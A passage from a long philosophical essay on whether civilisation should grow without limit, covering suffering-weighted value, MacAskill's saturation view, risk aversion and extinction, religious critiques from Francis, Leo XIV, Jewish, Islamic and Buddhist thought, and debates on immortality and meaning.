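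Someone who gives suffering extra weight can answer that the weight, k, applies only when one person suffers for another's happiness. The patient later enjoys what she suffered for, whereas a miserable person in one city gets nothing from happy people in another. This answers the case of the operation, but it makes the view one about fairness between people. The revised view still counts against growth, since new happy people can't compensate the miserable ones.

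Supporters of growth also argue that wealthier and wiser societies reduce suffering, as they have with anaesthetics, vaccines and famine relief. The record for animals is much worse, because people who get richer usually eat more meat. Even if suffering became rarer for both people and animals, the total would rise unless suffering per city fell as fast as the number of cities grew. If a civilisation became a million times larger while better laws cut the suffering in each city to a thousandth, total suffering would still rise a thousandfold. At k = 50 growth would now be good, since each city would be worth 10 − 0.05 = 9.95. The argument should therefore persuade people who give suffering a moderate extra weight, but not those who care only about total suffering.

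The ratio of 10 to 1 might also improve because great happiness could be as easy to create as great suffering. Carl Shulman suggested in 2012 that animals feel pain more intensely than pleasure because a single injury can end an animal's chance of breeding, while no single meal can secure it. People who designed digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance. Since far more people want happiness than want suffering for its own sake, most of the deliberate effort would go into happiness. These are good reasons to think the average could be very positive. But the same technology would make suffering easy to produce, which would help anyone who wanted to make threats.

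A compromise may be easier to reach than agreement on k. Suppose safeguards, such as bans on cruel industries and tests for feeling in digital minds, lower each city's happiness from 10 to 9.5 and its suffering from 1 to 0.1. At k = 1 the value of a city rises from 9 to 9.4, and at k = 50 it rises from −40 to 4.5. People who count only suffering would still prefer fewer cities, but they would much prefer the safeguards to unrestricted growth. If the safeguards lowered happiness to 8, the value at k = 1 would fall to 7.9, and people who use that weight would want something in return, perhaps support for settling a distant region. Vinding devotes a chapter of his book to this kind of cooperation.

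### Value that runs out as civilisation grows

The formula gives the trillionth city the same value as the first. Some philosophers reject this without putting suffering first. One view is that only average wellbeing matters, so a larger population of equally happy people is no better. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a middle position in which each additional person adds value, but less as the population grows.

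MacAskill offers a different reason for diminishing value in a draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). If technology could copy digital minds perfectly, then most theories that rank outcomes by wellbeing would recommend finding the most efficient happy mind and filling the universe with identical copies of it. MacAskill thinks such a future would be impoverished, because it would leave out countless other wonderful experiences. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with each good experience lighting up its own point and those close by. Further experiences of the same kind add less and less light. In his simplified version, the brightness of a region is

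φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1)

where x is the amount of wellbeing there. One unit gives 0.5, three give 0.75 and 99 give 0.99, but no amount gives 1. With nine regions in all, a civilisation of identical copies can never reach a value above 6, because each copy lights only its own region and up to five neighbours. A varied civilisation can come close to 9.

On this view, a larger civilisation is better mostly because it allows more variety, and total value has a ceiling. There is therefore little reason to fill the galaxy with copies of one successful society, or to limit growth soon. MacAskill suggests that value may grow almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of near-copies or more.

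MacAskill has more trouble with suffering. One option is to let the value of happiness level off while suffering counts in full. Suppose the happiness in N similar cities is worth 10N ÷ (1 + N/100), which never exceeds 1,000, and their suffering counts as −N. Adding cities then increases total value until there are about 216, and reduces it after that. Beyond 900 cities the civilisation is worse than nothing, even though k is only 1. MacAskill rejects this option because limiting only the value of good things would make preventing the worst outcomes outweigh every other aim, even when those outcomes were extremely improbable.

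His alternative is to limit the total badness of suffering too. More suffering would then hardly worsen a universe that already held enough of it, and in some cases it would be right to add an enormous amount of suffering for the sake of one life barely worth living. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. If he sets the limit on badness further from zero than the limit on goodness, some populations will be so large and miserable that no number of good lives can outweigh them, which amounts to a mild threshold view.

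Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill fitted the map of experiences to his own moral intuitions. MacAskill says he chose the mathematics to produce the results he wanted. Fitting a theory to moral judgements is normal in ethics, but it means someone who sees nothing wrong with a universe of blissful copies has little reason to accept his theory.

### Aversion to risk

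People can also refuse to bet on a vast civilisation because they dislike risk, even if they weigh happiness and suffering equally. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, considers four futures. He measures value in years of extremely happy life, and he admits that the probabilities are speculative.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
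| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly 1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

A donor can slightly lower the chance of extinction by giving to a charity that promotes a long happy future. Half of the probability taken from extinction moves to the best future, a third to the second, and a sixth to the miserable one, because the charity's work may make the future long without making it happy. On ordinary expected value, the donor should give.

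Pettigrew replaces ordinary expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. The weight of an outcome is

R(chance of something at least as good) − R(chance of something better)

where R describes a person's attitude to risk. Take R(x) = x². A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a coin toss between 100 new species and none at only 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she would rather be sure of seeing 49. In the table, the long happy future gets a weight of one in a trillion, and the miserable one gets about two in a billion. The worst future thus weighs 2,000 times as much as the best, though it is a thousand times less likely. Pettigrew finds that the donor should then prefer an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity. The result holds for any power above 1.5, which he considers mild aversion to risk.

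Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should choose as if they did. Suppose the leader of a group of eight hikers, all roped together, must decide whether to attempt a dangerous climb. Five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give more weight to the cautious. He recognises that many readers will take his conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong, and he does not present extinction as an attractive goal.

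Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain more naturally why many readers want the leader to turn back, though they don't claim such a duty exists. They also point out that present choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose a couple can have a cautious child now, who may be very happy or very unhappy, or a bold child later, who is certain to be fairly content. If the couple should defer to the risk attitude of whichever child they have, they should have waited if they have the cautious child and taken the gamble if they have the bold one, so either choice is wrong by that standard. Mogensen (2024) adds, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, that no known way of combining the interests of different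 possible populations makes this kind of deference work acceptably.

Their most practical objection is that extinction is a bad way to prevent a miserable future. If two policies reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a happy or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Humanity could end voluntarily only if nearly everyone stopped having children. Other routes, such as war or dangerous AI, might not kill everyone, and could leave the survivors in the misery the plan was supposed to prevent.

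Avoiding risk also differs from avoiding suffering. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, two planets each face a 30 per cent chance of dystopia, and the people on one have decided to die out. If they wait, they have an even chance of being able to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting therefore cuts the chance of dystopia there from 30 to 15 per cent, so people who only wanted to prevent suffering would wait. With R(x) = x², however, dying out at once scores better, at −2 against −15.5, because waiting also makes utopia less likely. This theory of risk may therefore not support the aims of somebody who cares mainly about suffering.

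### Fewer cities or none

People can reject a vast civilisation without wanting humanity to end. With k = 50, a trillion cities are worth −40 trillion and one city is worth −40. Keeping civilisation to one city avoids all but a trillionth of the loss without requiring anyone to die. Extinction would remove the remaining −40 from the formula's total, but the formula leaves out people's wish to live, their rights, and whatever suffering an attempt to end humanity would cause.

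Most writers who put suffering first oppose attempts to cause human extinction. Vinding says that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, an essay by Ajantaival argues that the most plausible minimalist views don't support violence or letting people die. Part of the reason is that a movement that seemed to threaten other people would lose the allies it needs for laws on factory farming or digital minds. Extinction would also leave wild animals on Earth, with nobody who might one day learn how to reduce their suffering.

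## Religious objections to limitless growth

People who put preventing suffering first could accept a larger civilisation if nobody in it suffered. Some religious objections to limitless growth would still apply, because they concern how people treat the world and what they live for.

### Francis and the technocratic paradigm

*Laudato Si’* (Francis, 2015) is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. It is about the environment and is addressed to everyone on the planet. Francis traces much of the damage to the environment to what he calls the technocratic paradigm, a habit of treating everything as formless material for people to master and reshape. He writes that people have always intervened in nature, but for a long time they worked with what it offered, and now they try to extract everything they can.

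Suppose an official with this habit surveys the valley and counts the river as megawatts, the forest as tonnes of timber, and the villagers as workers. The figures may all be accurate, but they give no reason to stop at any particular amount, so an uncut tree looks like waste unless it will fetch more later. Francis thinks this is how people come to accept "infinite or unlimited growth", perhaps without ever noticing that they made a choice.

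Francis adds that the idea of unlimited growth rests on the lie that the earth's goods are infinite. Economists who expect value to grow without more materials don't believe this, so the remark doesn't count against their position. The habit of seeing nature only as a resource can also persist without growth. A forester who cuts only as much as grows back each year may still see the forest only as timber. Francis therefore asks for changes in education, ways of life and spirituality as well as in policy.

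His most specific statement about growth is in paragraph 193. He writes that some people constantly consume and destroy while others can't yet live with dignity, so "the time has come to accept decreased growth in some parts of the world" to provide resources for healthy growth elsewhere. The English is ambiguous because "decreased growth" could describe an economy that slows from 3 per cent growth to 1 per cent, which is still growing. The Spanish and Italian versions use *decrecimiento* and *decrescita*, the words for degrowth.

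Whether poor countries would benefit if rich countries consumed less depends on how it happened. If worldwide emissions were capped at 40 units, rich countries that cut theirs from 25 to 15 would let the others increase theirs from 15 to 25. Without a cap or transfers of money, rich people who bought less coffee and copper might make the sellers poorer.

In 2023 Francis restated his diagnosis in *Laudate Deum* and added that AI and other recent technologies are based on the idea of a human being with no limits. His successor made that idea a main target of his criticism.

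### Leo XIV on Babel, limits and pace

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, and the Vatican published it on 25 May.

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. At Babel, people with a single language build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. In the Book of Nehemiah, families and trades rebuild the walls of ruined Jerusalem, each repairing a section. Leo accepts building, but he fears projects whose builders pursue domination, make everyone alike and claim to need nobody else. He writes that "no single hand is sufficient" for the world's challenges, a line the Catholic magazine Omnes quotes in his defence. The contrast supports shared control but doesn't settle who should share it, since Nehemiah told the neighbouring peoples that they had no claim in Jerusalem.

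*AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that AI is a tool, like a hammer that can build a house or serve as a weapon. Leo denies that AI is morally neutral, because it reflects the aims of those who make and use it. When she helped present the encyclical, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) similarly said that today's technologies "carry cultures and bear moral architectures". A hammer is a poor comparison for a system whose maker decides what it will tell millions of people, although ITIF is right that this doesn't make the maker's aims bad.

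Leo also argues, against transhumanism, that human limits are not errors for engineers to correct. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and to extend human abilities. At the presentation, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, welcomed medical technology but criticised transhumanists for making "the overcoming of every limit" their highest ideal (Fernandez, 2026). Leo thinks people learn to care for one another and to recognise one another's dignity partly through weakness and failure. Omnes denies that this glorifies suffering, since the claim is only that people can learn things from frailty that they can't learn from technical thinking.

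The boundary between medicine and the removal of human limits is hard to draw. Suppose a drug prevents several diseases of old age and so adds twenty healthy years to people's lives. It is medicine, which Leo accepts, and it also pushes back a human limit. He could say that he objects to the ideal of removing every limit, not to removing this one. But later drugs might each add another twenty years, and the same defence would apply to each. A society could then approve every step as medicine and arrive at the condition Leo opposes.

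Leo writes that going more slowly does not mean opposing progress. The official in the valley who waits a year for news isn't opposed to development either. But ITIF argues that waiting may mean losing benefits such as better diagnoses for patients who have few doctors. It compares a policy focused on risk to a food policy that prevents contamination but neglects hunger. A government could meet much of this objection by setting different speeds for different technologies, for example by quickly approving a tested diagnostic tool while holding back a new system whose effects nobody understands.

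Other critics doubt Leo's remedies. The Faith & Reason Institute's *Markets, Mercy, and True Prudence* argues that heavy regulation would favour the large companies he distrusts, because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists while small firms and charities can't. The Anglican newspaper Church Times says his proposals seem to assume a benevolent and far-sighted international system, which may never have existed.

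Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Leo asks for too little. Leo does not discuss AGI or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it, although a Vatican document of January 2025 did. He suggests retraining for workers who lose their jobs, but this would help little if machines could also do the new jobs. He also mentions new kinds of taxation, but Transformer finds him vague about them. His case for limits is therefore least developed for AGI, which might produce the fastest growth of any technology.

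### Sabbath, balance and the right amount

Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist writers give other reasons to limit growth, and each implies a different kind of limit.

The Jewish Sabbath limits when people may work. Francis recounts the biblical law, under which people and their animals rested every seventh day and farmers left their fields unsown every seventh year. In *The Sabbath* (1951), Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel accepted that gaining control of the physical world is one of humanity's tasks, but he thought people who do nothing else forget what the control is for. The ancient philosopher Philo had defended the Sabbath to Greek readers as a break that sends people back to work refreshed. Heschel rejected this defense because it makes rest serve production, whereas he believed the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath.

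Heschel also cites a rabbinic comment on the command to do all one's work in six days. Since nobody can ever finish, the rabbis said, a person should rest as if all the work were done. Mill, Keynes and Rawls each had to say how much was enough before a society could stop, whereas someone who keeps the Sabbath stops on Friday evening whether or not they have enough.

However, a regular pause slows growth without ending it. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year but stands still every seventh year is about 13 times as large after a century, instead of 19 times. People also find ways around the pause. Debts lapsed in the seventh year, so lenders stopped lending as it approached, until the sage Hillel introduced a document that let them collect through a court. Jewish law also makes an exception for urgent work, since saving a life overrides the Sabbath, so a doctor can accept the pause and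 still treat a dying patient.

The Islamic covenant *Al-Mizan* (Llewellyn and Khalid, 2024) treats the limit on growth as a matter of proportion that applies every day. Llewellyn and Khalid consulted more than 300 Islamic institutions and international partners on the first draft. The title means "the balance" and comes from a Quranic passage in which God raises the heavens, sets up the balance and tells people not to exceed it. The next verse, as quoted in UNEP's *Al-Mizan*, also tells them to "establish weight in justice". The same word covers the order of nature and a merchant's scales, so taking too much from a river resembles cheating a customer.

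In Islamic thought, people hold the earth as trustees for God, to whom they must answer. They may farm the land and improve it, but may not use it up. This duty doesn't depend on scarcity. A saying attributed to Muhammad tells believers not to waste water even when they wash in a flowing river. The duty also binds later generations, so keeping a valley intact to let them choose to destroy it would defeat the purpose of the trust.

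It is hard to define the balance, because farming changed the earth long before industry did and the climate has always changed. Muslims can answer with particular duties, such as leaving water for neighbours and animals, but they may disagree about a dam that would harm a river and supply a city with electricity. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2024) notes that Islam has no supreme authority like the Vatican, so the covenant's influence depends on persuasion.

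Buddhist economists start their objection with people's wants. E. F. Schumacher, who had advised the government of Burma, argued in *Buddhist Economics* (1966) that consumption is only a means to wellbeing, so a rational person would seek the most wellbeing from the least consumption. Suppose a man has ten wants and can satisfy eight of them. He works longer and satisfies all ten, but advertisements and richer colleagues give him five new wants, so he has satisfied two thirds of his wants instead of four fifths. He could instead have given up the two wants he couldn't satisfy at first and had everything he wanted.

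By this arithmetic alone, we should also tell hungry people to want less food. The Thai monk P. A. Payutto avoids that conclusion in his own *Buddhist Economics* (1992) by distinguishing craving for pleasure from the desire for wellbeing. Someone who eats for taste can always want another dish, but someone who eats to be healthy needs a definite amount. Hungry people have not yet had that amount, and Buddhist texts count poverty as suffering for laypeople. The distinction works well for food but is harder to apply to knowledge or a longer healthy life, which people may want without limit even for the sake of wellbeing.

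### Hubris, idolatry and ingratitude

Religious writers often combine the objections of hubris, idolatry and ingratitude, which need separate answers. A man who keeps enlarging his house is guilty of hubris if he digs into the hillside without knowing whether it will hold. He is guilty of idolatry if he works so hard to pay for the house that he never sees the family he is building it for, and of ingratitude if he pulls down a beautiful old room only because the new one will be slightly larger.

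In the religious version, hubris means claiming powers that belong to God. Francis describes sin as people presuming to take God's place and refusing to accept that they are creatures. The secular version of the objection concerns knowledge and consent. The Acton Institute, which defends free markets on Christian grounds, finds in Leo's letter something like economist Friedrich Hayek's "fatal conceit", the belief that planners can know enough to design a society. A secular critic can add that nobody should risk other people's lives on such a belief.

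This is a serious objection to launching self-copying probes, but it applies equally to a government that thinks it can set quotas for the whole world. It is also weaker than the religious version in one respect. It allows people to use a power once they have learned enough and those affected have agreed, while the religious version forbids them to use a power that belongs to God, however skilled they become.

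The objection that growth can become an idol hardly depends on belief in God, because anyone can mistake a means for an end. Pope Francis writes that people now have "too many means and only a few insubstantial ends". The tailor in Keynes's story makes this mistake by always choosing to be owed double next year rather than be paid now. MacAskill and Kelly avoid it in theory, because they value wealth and choice for what people can do with them. But a society that followed their advice could still make it in practice, if every institution rewarded people for producing more and nobody asked what the extra output was for.

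A believer can apply the charge of idolatry to more things than an atheist can. If God is the highest end, then human happiness, national survival and even a long reflection on ethics can become idols. If a utilitarian thinks happiness is the highest end, only someone who already disagrees about ethics can accuse them of overvaluing it.

Ingratitude seems possible only if someone has given something. Pope Francis distinguishes nature, which people can study and control, from creation, which they should receive as a gift. He recalls that Saint Francis asked the friars to leave part of their garden uncultivated so that wild flowers could grow and turn people's minds to God. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) extends the idea to the human body, treating it as given and as the starting point for a person's identity.

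G. A. Cohen defended a secular version of this objection in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists, even if they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. A museum that burned a good painting to make room for a marginally better one would be valuing paintings only for the amount of value they hold. If Cohen is right, the reason to keep a forest doesn't have to depend on God or on the options the forest preserves, and greater total value elsewhere doesn't automatically outweigh it.

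His argument applies only to what is good, so it gives no reason to keep malaria, even though malaria is also part of the world as people found it. Believers must also decide what to accept. Francis answers that God created a world in need of development, and that some of its evils are like the pains of childbirth, which draw people into working with God. On this view, gratitude can't mean leaving everything as it is.

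### Religious reasons to grow

Many believers have gone further and treated development as a duty. In *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Pope Paul VI called development the new name for peace. He considered industry necessary for economic growth and human progress, and wanted a world in which the beggar Lazarus could sit at the rich man's table. He also said that no one may keep surplus goods while others lack necessities. A country that could end its people's hunger by growing therefore does wrong if it stays poor out of reverence for nature. But the duty depends on need, and Paul VI thought that people are stunted when they pursue possessions single-mindedly. He therefore gave rich countries more reason to share than to double their incomes again.

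The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner offered a broader basis for changing the world in *The Human Factor* (1993), where he called human beings "created co-creators". As creatures, they depend on God and on nature, but God has made them free to help bring about the future. Hefner wanted that future to be wholesome for the natural world that produced them, so even his view doesn't justify everything people can build. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Leo, similarly proposes judging the new technologies by what they will do for "the least among us".

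The theologian Stanley Hauerwas attacked the idea of co-creation in a 1983 response to John Paul II. Genesis says that God finished creating and rested on the seventh day, so in Hauerwas's view people don't have to complete the work. The dispute is over whether God left part of creation for people to do. If he did, they would be wrong to stop too early, but if creation is already complete, constant improvement looks like a failure to trust him.

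Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that people should use science to bring every dead ancestor back to life, and settle other planets to make room for them. He despised ordinary progress because each generation enjoys what its parents died without. Benjamin complained that no later gain can help the dead, but Fedorov's plan would. About 117 billion people have ever been born, enough to fill fourteen planets as crowded as the Earth is now, so Fedorov's expansion has a rough size as well as a definite purpose. Many Christians would call it hubris, since they expect God to raise the dead. Fedorov also made little allowance for ancestors who might not want to return.

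Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that humanity will eventually converge on the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. The Vatican warned Catholics about his work in 1962, but Pope Francis cites him approvingly in a note to *Laudato Si’*. The biologist Peter Medawar objected in 1961 that Teilhard had presented a vision as if it were science. Evolution does produce simpler organisms as well as more complex ones. Even for those who share Teilhard's vision, it is doubtful support for settling the galaxy, since he thought humans were being drawn together partly because they had filled the surface of a round planet and had nowhere else to spread.

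All four writers support growth that serves a particular goal or meets a particular test, such as an end to need, a wholesome world, the return of the dead or union with God. None of them supports growing first and deciding later what the growth is for.

### Religious reasons in a plural society

A government can't justify telling atheists to consume less by saying that the earth belongs to God. Rawls held that when citizens decide fundamental political questions, they should be able to justify their votes with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He allowed religious arguments as long as people also gave such reasons in due course. Francis replies that ethical principles never appear in the abstract, and that religious language doesn't make a principle worthless in public debate. His point applies to Cohen's argument about existing value and Heschel's about rest, which people can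 assess without sharing a faith, but not to a claim that rests only on scripture.

Defenders of religious arguments also reply that the case for growth depends on a contested view of the good. The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and secularism, describes AI as representing an "alternative moral infrastructure" whose values are efficiency, autonomy and scale. In an older example from Thailand, the activist Sulak Sivaraksa says that Sarit Thanarat's military government told monks in about 1960 to stop preaching contentment, because it thought contented people would not work for economic development. Such a policy violates even neutrality of aim, because it is meant to discourage a particular view of the good.

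The reply shows that the case for growth also needs a defence, but it doesn't show that the religious arguments are correct. It also works better against growth for its own sake than against growth that cures diseases, since nearly everyone has reason to want the cures.

American courts have had to decide whether a plural society may enforce a limit on work that began as a religious rule. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld laws that closed shops on Sundays. It accepted that Christians had introduced such laws for religious reasons, but held that a state could keep them to give everyone a common day of rest. A shop that closes alone loses customers to its rivals, so a shared day off may need a law. On the same day, in *Braunfeld v. Brown*, the Court ruled against Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia who already closed on Saturdays and could not afford to close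 on Sundays as well. Letting each shop choose its own day would have been fairer to them, but families and friends would then have had no shared day off.

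## Whether meaning requires limits and an end

Some philosophers defend a much stricter limit than a shared day off, which interrupts work only until the next morning. They think a human life has to end to have meaning. They argue from what it takes to want, value or care about anything, whereas Leo XIV's defence of human limits rests on his faith. If they are right about people, a civilisation may need an end too, and planning for endless continuation would be a mistake.

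### Boredom in an endless life

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the same biological age for 300 years. By now everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks anyone would end up like this. He distinguishes conditional desires, such as wanting a good meal if one is going to be alive anyway, from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

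1. Anyone who lives long enough will satisfy every categorical desire they now have, or lose interest in it.
2. They will then either become intolerably bored or develop new and different categorical desires.
3. If they are intolerably bored, they have no reason to go on living.
4. If their desires are completely different, they have no reason now to want that future, because they can't see it as theirs.
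5. So nobody now has a reason to live for ever.

Jeff McMahan's example of a drastic cure supports the fourth step. A twenty-year-old has five years to live. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but she would come to hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. But an immortal would change gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads of a rope, and Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a small child has good reason to grow up even though she has almost none of the desires she will have at forty.

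The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the first step. In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish version of a 1994 article, Fischer (2016) distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney only to overcome a fear of heights may be delighted and never want to climb again. The pleasures of music, sex and good food are repeatable, because people who have enjoyed them usually want them again after a while. An immortal could alternate such pleasures with friendship and intellectual work. Fischer also asks why an endless life would have to be free of boredom throughout, when people consider mortal lives worth living despite long dull periods.

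Shelly Kagan replies that after billions of paintings even a new one would no longer engage anybody. Christopher Belshaw points out that people forget, so someone could enjoy *Hamlet* again every few centuries. Roy Perrett finds that prospect nauseating, since such a person would keep losing track of their own progress. Nobody has lived long enough to test any of this, and *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people might enjoy living for ever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

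How risky the bet is depends on whether a person can choose to let their life end. Fischer (2022), in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life*, adopts Stephen Cave's distinction between true immortality, which makes death impossible, and medical immortality, which only removes disease and ageing. He cites an estimate that medically immortal people would live about 6,000 years on average before dying by accident or murder. That implies a yearly risk of roughly one in 6,000, so half of them would die within about 4,200 years. Elina is medically immortal, and she can stop taking the elixir.

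*Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a willingness to choose another week of life every week, and calls this equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The two differ because a person who decides weekly can respond to boredom when it comes. Williams's argument may therefore justify refusing true immortality, but it is a poor reason to refuse a cure for ageing. For someone whose aims stay much the same, a longer life with the option to end it is a clear case of option value.

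Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, thinks the greatest danger for an immortal is a change in what the world offers. A man who loves speaking his language with other people may outlive everyone else who knows it. His desire is as strong as ever, but he can no longer satisfy it. The fisherman who lost his plot on the lake faced this problem within an ordinary lifetime. If growth after AGI changed the world much faster, people could outlive what they value without living longer than they do now.

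### Scarcity, loss and newcomers

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler agrees with Williams's conclusion, but IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, reports that he doesn't think Williams's examples are really about immortality. His own argument is that valuing something includes giving it priority over other things, and that people have to set priorities because their time is limited. Someone with endless time could get round to everything, so they would not need priorities and could not value things in the way people do now.

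But even endless time doesn't allow a person to do everything. A father who works late on the evening of his seven-year-old daughter's school play can't see it a century later, so he has to choose between the two. Scheffler is right that people would choose less carefully if nothing were scarce, but many things would be scarce even for someone who couldn't die.

Martin Hägglund makes a related argument in *This Life* (2019). He says that to care about something is to try to sustain it, which people can do only if they believe they could lose it. He concludes that nobody would care about anything in an eternal life where nothing could be lost. This follows if he is right about caring, but a life without death need not be like that, because an immortal could still lose a friend or fail at a task. His premise about caring is also doubtful. If a mother learned that her son would always be safe,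 she would stop worrying about him, but she could still love him and want his company.

Martha Nussbaum once held that several virtues depend on mortality. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), her book on Greek ethics, she wrote that each major Aristotelian virtue "seems inseparable from a risk of harm" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). She later argued that the Greek gods can't be brave, since they can't die. In a 2013 essay she withdrew the claim that human values need death, and treated it as a false consolation. People who lived for ever could still face pain, effort and failure. A medically immortal firefighter would need at least as much courage as a mortal one, since she could lose thousands of years of life.

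Hans Jonas's argument in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992) is about society more than the person who dies. If room is limited, fewer deaths mean fewer births. Newcomers see the world for the first time and ask questions that older people have stopped asking, so a society with hardly any births would lose its main source of renewal. In the constant population described earlier, in which 8 billion people live to 80, a quarter are under twenty. If they lived 6,000 years on average, births would fall from 100 million a year to about 1.3 million, and only one person in 300 would be under twenty.

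This is a serious harm, and it is worse if the people who never leave include dictators. But the harm is to society and to children who are never born, so it doesn't show that death is good for the person dying. A society could also create turnover in other ways, for example by limiting how long anyone may hold office, though this works only while officeholders obey the limit.

### Completion without death

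People who say that a life needs an end may really want it to be complete, which doesn't require death. A novelist might finish her last book at sixty and live to ninety, or she might die halfway through it. Death prevents completion at least as often as it brings it. *The Cost of Dying* (Demirli, 2025) credits David Furley and Nussbaum with the view that death is bad partly because it interrupts what people are doing.

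David Velleman, who argued that unwanted options can harm people, also argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of its good and bad moments. He compares two lives that each include ten unhappy years of marriage followed by contentment. In one, the person divorces, finds happiness with somebody else and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the couple build a happy marriage on what they learned from their troubles. Velleman thinks the second life is better, even if the moments in both are equally good, because later events gave the bad years a point.

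Fischer accepts Velleman's further claim that a narrative explains a life, and each of its parts, through its ending. An endless life as a whole could never have such a narrative. But it could contain any number of stories that end, such as the story of a marriage that is resolved decades before either spouse dies.

In *Midlife* (2017), Kieran Setiya uses Aristotle's distinction between telic and atelic activities. Telic activities, such as walking home or writing a report, aim at an end point and finish when they reach it. Atelic activities, such as going for a stroll or listening to music, have no such point. The test in Fischer's article is whether every part of an activity is also an instance of that activity. Enjoying oneself passes, but walking from A to B does not, because no proper part of the walk is itself a walk from A to B. Setiya observes that people who care only about telic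 activities are always either short of their goal or finished with it, so each success removes something that gave their life meaning. In a later note, Fischer agrees that telic activities can lose their appeal once people achieve the goal, whereas some atelic ones can stay compelling indefinitely.

This may explain Elina's trouble better than the length of her life does. It also means that a good life can include completed projects without ever reaching a point where it ought to end.

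### A woman who never chooses

Completing a project usually requires giving up others. Suppose a woman of 25 could become a surgeon, a violin maker or a translator, and will work until she is 65. Each occupation takes ten years to learn, and a year of learning is worth 2 to her. A year of practising the one occupation that suits her is worth 10, and a year of practising either of the others is worth 4. She has to train in an occupation for two years to find out how well it suits her.

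| Policy | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random and stay | 10 × 2 + 30 × 6 | 200 |
| Try each for two years, then stay with the best | 14 × 2 + 26 × 10 | 288 |
| Never settle on one | 40 × 2 | 80 |

Keeping her options open for six years is well worth it, but keeping them open for ever is the worst of the three policies. As in the valley, an option is valuable because somebody will eventually use what they learn. Because her time is limited, delay leaves her less of it to practise an occupation. If she had 6,000 years, she could practise all three in turn, so a longer life would reduce the conflict between keeping her options open and achieving something.

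More time would not remove the conflict in her marriage. If she and her partner each intend to leave as soon as somebody better appears, neither can safely give up a job to move with the other. They can rely on each other only if they give up some options. If she refuses to commit to anyone, she will still lose some options over time, such as having children or growing old with someone who has known her since her twenties. Nobody can keep every option open, because some disappear unless people take them.

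A little experimental evidence suggests that irrevocable choices can be more satisfying. In a study by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002), photography students kept one of two prints they had made. Those who could not exchange it later liked it more than those who could, although other students mostly preferred to be able to change their minds. But choosing a photograph is a small matter, and a way out can be vital in larger choices. Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) found that suicide among women and domestic violence both fell in American states that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A commitment should therefore be hard enough to break that people can rely on it, but not so hard that they can't escape a cruel partner.

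A society can avoid much of this conflict because its members can make different choices. If one woman becomes a surgeon and another makes violins, their society keeps both professions, even though each woman has given one up. A society has to choose as a person does only when everyone must live with the same result, as with a dam or a constitution.

### From mortal people to an endless civilisation

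The arguments about death have the same difficulty when philosophers apply them to civilisations. A civilisation can last forever even though everyone in it dies. Its members need never become as bored as Elina, because *Hamlet* is new to each generation. They still have the limited time and the risk of loss that Scheffler and Hägglund, respectively, think people need. Jonas's argument even favours a civilisation's continuing, since he values death for making room for newcomers.

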